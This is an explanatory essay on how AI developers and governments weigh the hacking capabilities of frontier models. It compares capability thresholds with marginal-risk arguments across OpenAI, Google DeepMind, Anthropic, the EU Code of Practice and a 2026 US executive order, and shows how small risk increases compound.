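AI companies use two kinds of test. A capability threshold is a level of skill, fixed in advance, above which a company must add safeguards regardless of what other models can do. Marginal risk is the harm that one model would add to what people can already do with other tools:

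marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose hackers would do $100 million of damage next year with existing tools, and $103 million if a company also released its new model. The model's marginal risk is only $3 million, even though the model may be far above the company's threshold. Evidence that earlier models have the same capabilities suggests that the marginal risk is small, but the new model is still above the threshold.

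| Decision | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| How securely to contain a model during tests | What the model can do and tends to do |
| How heavily to guard its weights against theft | What it can do, and whether a thief could download something as good |
| Whether to offer it to everyone | What it can do, and what it adds to the models people already have |
| How fast other companies should repair their software | What attackers can already use |
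| Whether to revise forecasts of AI progress | Whether the capability is ahead of trend |

Containment is the clearest case in which novelty doesn't matter. A "nothing new" verdict would mean the problem is larger, because if any frontier model of July 2026 could have broken into Hugging Face, every developer that tests such models needs better containment.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the higher one, Critical, if it can find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target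 given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

A model that only does old things faster can still reach High, because removing a bottleneck is enough. But the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters, because a model that found thousands of flaws but could exploit none would not meet the parts of the definitions that concern flaws.

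One of OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which dangers to track is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of this baseline. The comparison includes scale, cost and the kind of attacker, so an attack that experts could already carry out for $1 million may still count as net new if a model lets a novice do it for $1,000.

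OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time on 1 September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen solutions in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Astra found and used two zero-days during this test. In expert-led tests, it built a full attack on a hardened browser. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), and had planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

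Eight weeks after Astra's designation, OpenAI released Terra, a cheaper model that also met the threshold (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). The framework describes Critical capabilities in general as bringing "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Since Astra was a precedent by October, OpenAI could have argued that Terra was not Critical if it had compared Terra only with the models already on sale. It instead applied the specific test of what the model can do, and kept the protections it had built for Astra.

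The framework may change. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version in late October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, said the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

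### When a rival has released a comparable model

All three leading American developers take rivals' models into account, in different ways.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). The last condition sets no absolute minimum, so if the other developer's protection is very poor, OpenAI's could be only slightly better and still meet it.

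Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals' models as one of several factors in deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company may also guard a model's weights less heavily if the model is not meaningfully different from public ones with weaker security. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to keep its protections stronger than a rival's or to announce each adjustment.

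A replication is a stronger argument for release when the rival's model has few protections, because that model lowers the marginal risk of a release only to the extent that attackers can use it. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, has considerable hacking skill, but its safeguards blocked every simulated attack task for ordinary users. Its existence would therefore be a poor reason for another company to release a similarly skilled model without safeguards.

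Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has no clause that lowers a required level of safeguards when a rival does worse. Such a clause is less necessary since February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic may be right that the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued, but every other developer can give the same reason for not acting alone.

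Anthropic can justify going ahead by arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", an argument it calls marginal risk. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. If Anthropic relies on the argument even partly while the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small.

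The policy includes stricter promises for some situations. Anthropic will delay a model if necessary when the company has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. These promises cover only models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a lead in hacking alone would not trigger them.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A narrower provision in the Code lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for example by skipping the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and the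 developer must have no good reason to think the reference model's risks unacceptable. METR (2025) gives the provision its own section in a sample framework for developers.

The developer must also know a good deal about the reference model's design and safeguards, which is easy with its own earlier models but difficult with a rival's closed one. So the marginal-risk argument that a competitor already sells something just as dangerous does not meet the Code's test, which requires a model that is just as safe. The clause in OpenAI's voluntary framework also could not exempt it from its legal duties. OpenAI describes how it handles European and Californian requirements in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

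### Was it right to restrict Mythos Preview?

The four capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers hacking, so the case for restricting Mythos Preview in April has to rest on what a general release would have added.

If earlier models could do everything Mythos Preview did, the restriction would have protected almost nobody. The replications support that premise only for finding flaws, and only partly. Earlier public models rarely managed to build exploits for hard targets. An invented example shows why the difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters. Suppose a group of amateur attackers relies entirely on AI. Public models find 80 flaws and can exploit 1 per cent of them. A new model finds 90 and can exploit 70 per cent, close to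 Mythos Preview's success rate in Anthropic's Firefox test.

| What the new model improves | Flaws found | Share exploited | Expected working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Finding only | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |
| Exploiting only | 80 | 70% | 56 |
| Both | 90 | 70% | 63 |

These attackers gain almost nothing if a model only gets better at finding flaws, but they get 70 times as many working exploits if it gets better at exploiting them. The model's ability to build exploits is therefore still a reason to restrict it, even if older models could have found every flaw it finds.

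The case is weaker for skilled attackers, so a claim about marginal risk is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. If a spy agency's staff could already exploit 40 of the 80 flaws, for example, the new model would raise that total to 63, an increase of just over half.

A developer could also release the flaw-finding capability and withhold exploit-building, which would give defenders most of what they need. But defenders also use exploits to confirm reported flaws. OpenAI made a similar compromise with Astra, restricting advanced security work to vetted users while letting everyone use the rest of the model.

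A restriction can also become less justified as other models catch up. Within weeks GPT-5.5 had narrowed the gap with Mythos Preview in building exploits, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol had almost matched it on ExploitBench. The marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview with equally good safeguards was therefore probably much smaller in July than in April. The April decision could still have been right, because even a three-month restriction gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can look for them with the same tool.

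### The American measures of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing of frontier models. The National Security Agency is to run classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities, and officials are to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

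Taking part is voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may ask the government whether a model is covered, and may give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement. Trump had called off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

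Coverage depends on what a model can do, so a developer could not avoid it by showing that a competitor's model was just as good. If officials set the threshold at the level of Mythos Preview and never raise it, nearly every frontier model will soon be covered. Raising it as models improve would limit coverage to the newest models, but a capability that alarmed the government in 2026 could then go unexamined in 2027.

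Officials do not appear to have publicly distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. The benchmarks are for "advanced cyber capabilities", and one law firm's summary, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), groups the two skills as "vulnerability identification and exploitation capabilities". The tests may score them separately, but outsiders can't check because the tests are classified. If there is only one combined score, a model that is excellent at finding bugs but builds few exploits could receive the same label as a model that does both.

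In June the government took a more forceful step, suspending foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on the market, reportedly including Claude Fable. Suspending a whole model removes both skills, so foreign defenders lose a way to find flaws in their own software and attackers lose a way to get exploits. How much this protects against attacks depends on what else those attackers can use. Foreigners could still download open-weight models, but in July Barry judged the best of them to be at about the level of Anthropic's models from the previous winter. The suspension would achieve little against attacks within that level, but it could achieve more against harder ones if no other company sold foreigners an equivalent model.

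### Risk that grows in small steps

Comparing each model with the best one already available has a serious weakness, because small increases in risk compound. If each new model makes serious attacks 10 per cent more likely than the last one did, and companies treat an increase of that size as nothing new, then after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start, even though every verdict was correct. The problem is worse when companies compare themselves with one another, since each can use another's release to justify its own.

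Defenders of the comparison reply that withholding a capability people already have has drawbacks and prevents little harm. This argument is strong when the existing model is open-weight, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. It is weaker when the existing model runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can still add safeguards or cut off customers. It fails if nobody has properly tested whether the existing model can do the same. In AISLE's first experiment, for example, no model built an exploit, so the experiment would not have justified a company's decision to release an exploit-building model without safeguards.

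A fixed baseline date answers part of the objection. If a company compares every model with the tools of 2021 and requires new safeguards once the risk is 50 per cent above that level, the fifth release in the example triggers them (1.1⁵ is about 1.61), even though it is only slightly more dangerous than the fourth.

The frameworks already contain several such baselines. OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline. Google DeepMind measures the extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a scarce expert whom it would have to recruit if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. A rival's 2026 model that can also replace the expert does not change the result of that test.

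Google DeepMind also guards against small increases adding up unnoticed. When deciding whether to repeat its full assessment, it compares an updated model with the last version it fully assessed, which may not be the last version it released. Suppose an increase of 10 points on some test is enough to matter, and each update adds 4. No update would qualify if compared with the previous version, but the third is 12 points above the last assessed version, so it does. Google DeepMind must also believe that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk, so the procedure still leaves room for judgement.

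Fixed dates don't help with the clauses on rivals, because those clauses use whatever is on the market now as the baseline. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could limit the drift, but only if OpenAI measures the increase from a fixed starting point. If it resets that point with each adjustment, ten small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

An old baseline also becomes uninformative as models improve. By late 2026 every frontier model was far beyond the tools of 2021, so comparing a model with those tools can't show whether withholding it would prevent any harm. A company can sensibly compare a model with tools from a fixed date to decide whether a capability needs safeguards, and with models already on the market to estimate what delaying its release would achieve.

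Even then, no company is responsible for the total risk. Anthropic's promise to admit high absolute risk would at least make the total visible, but five companies could each truthfully report that the total is high and its own share is small, and all go ahead. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. The June order falls well short of that because developers can decline to take part.
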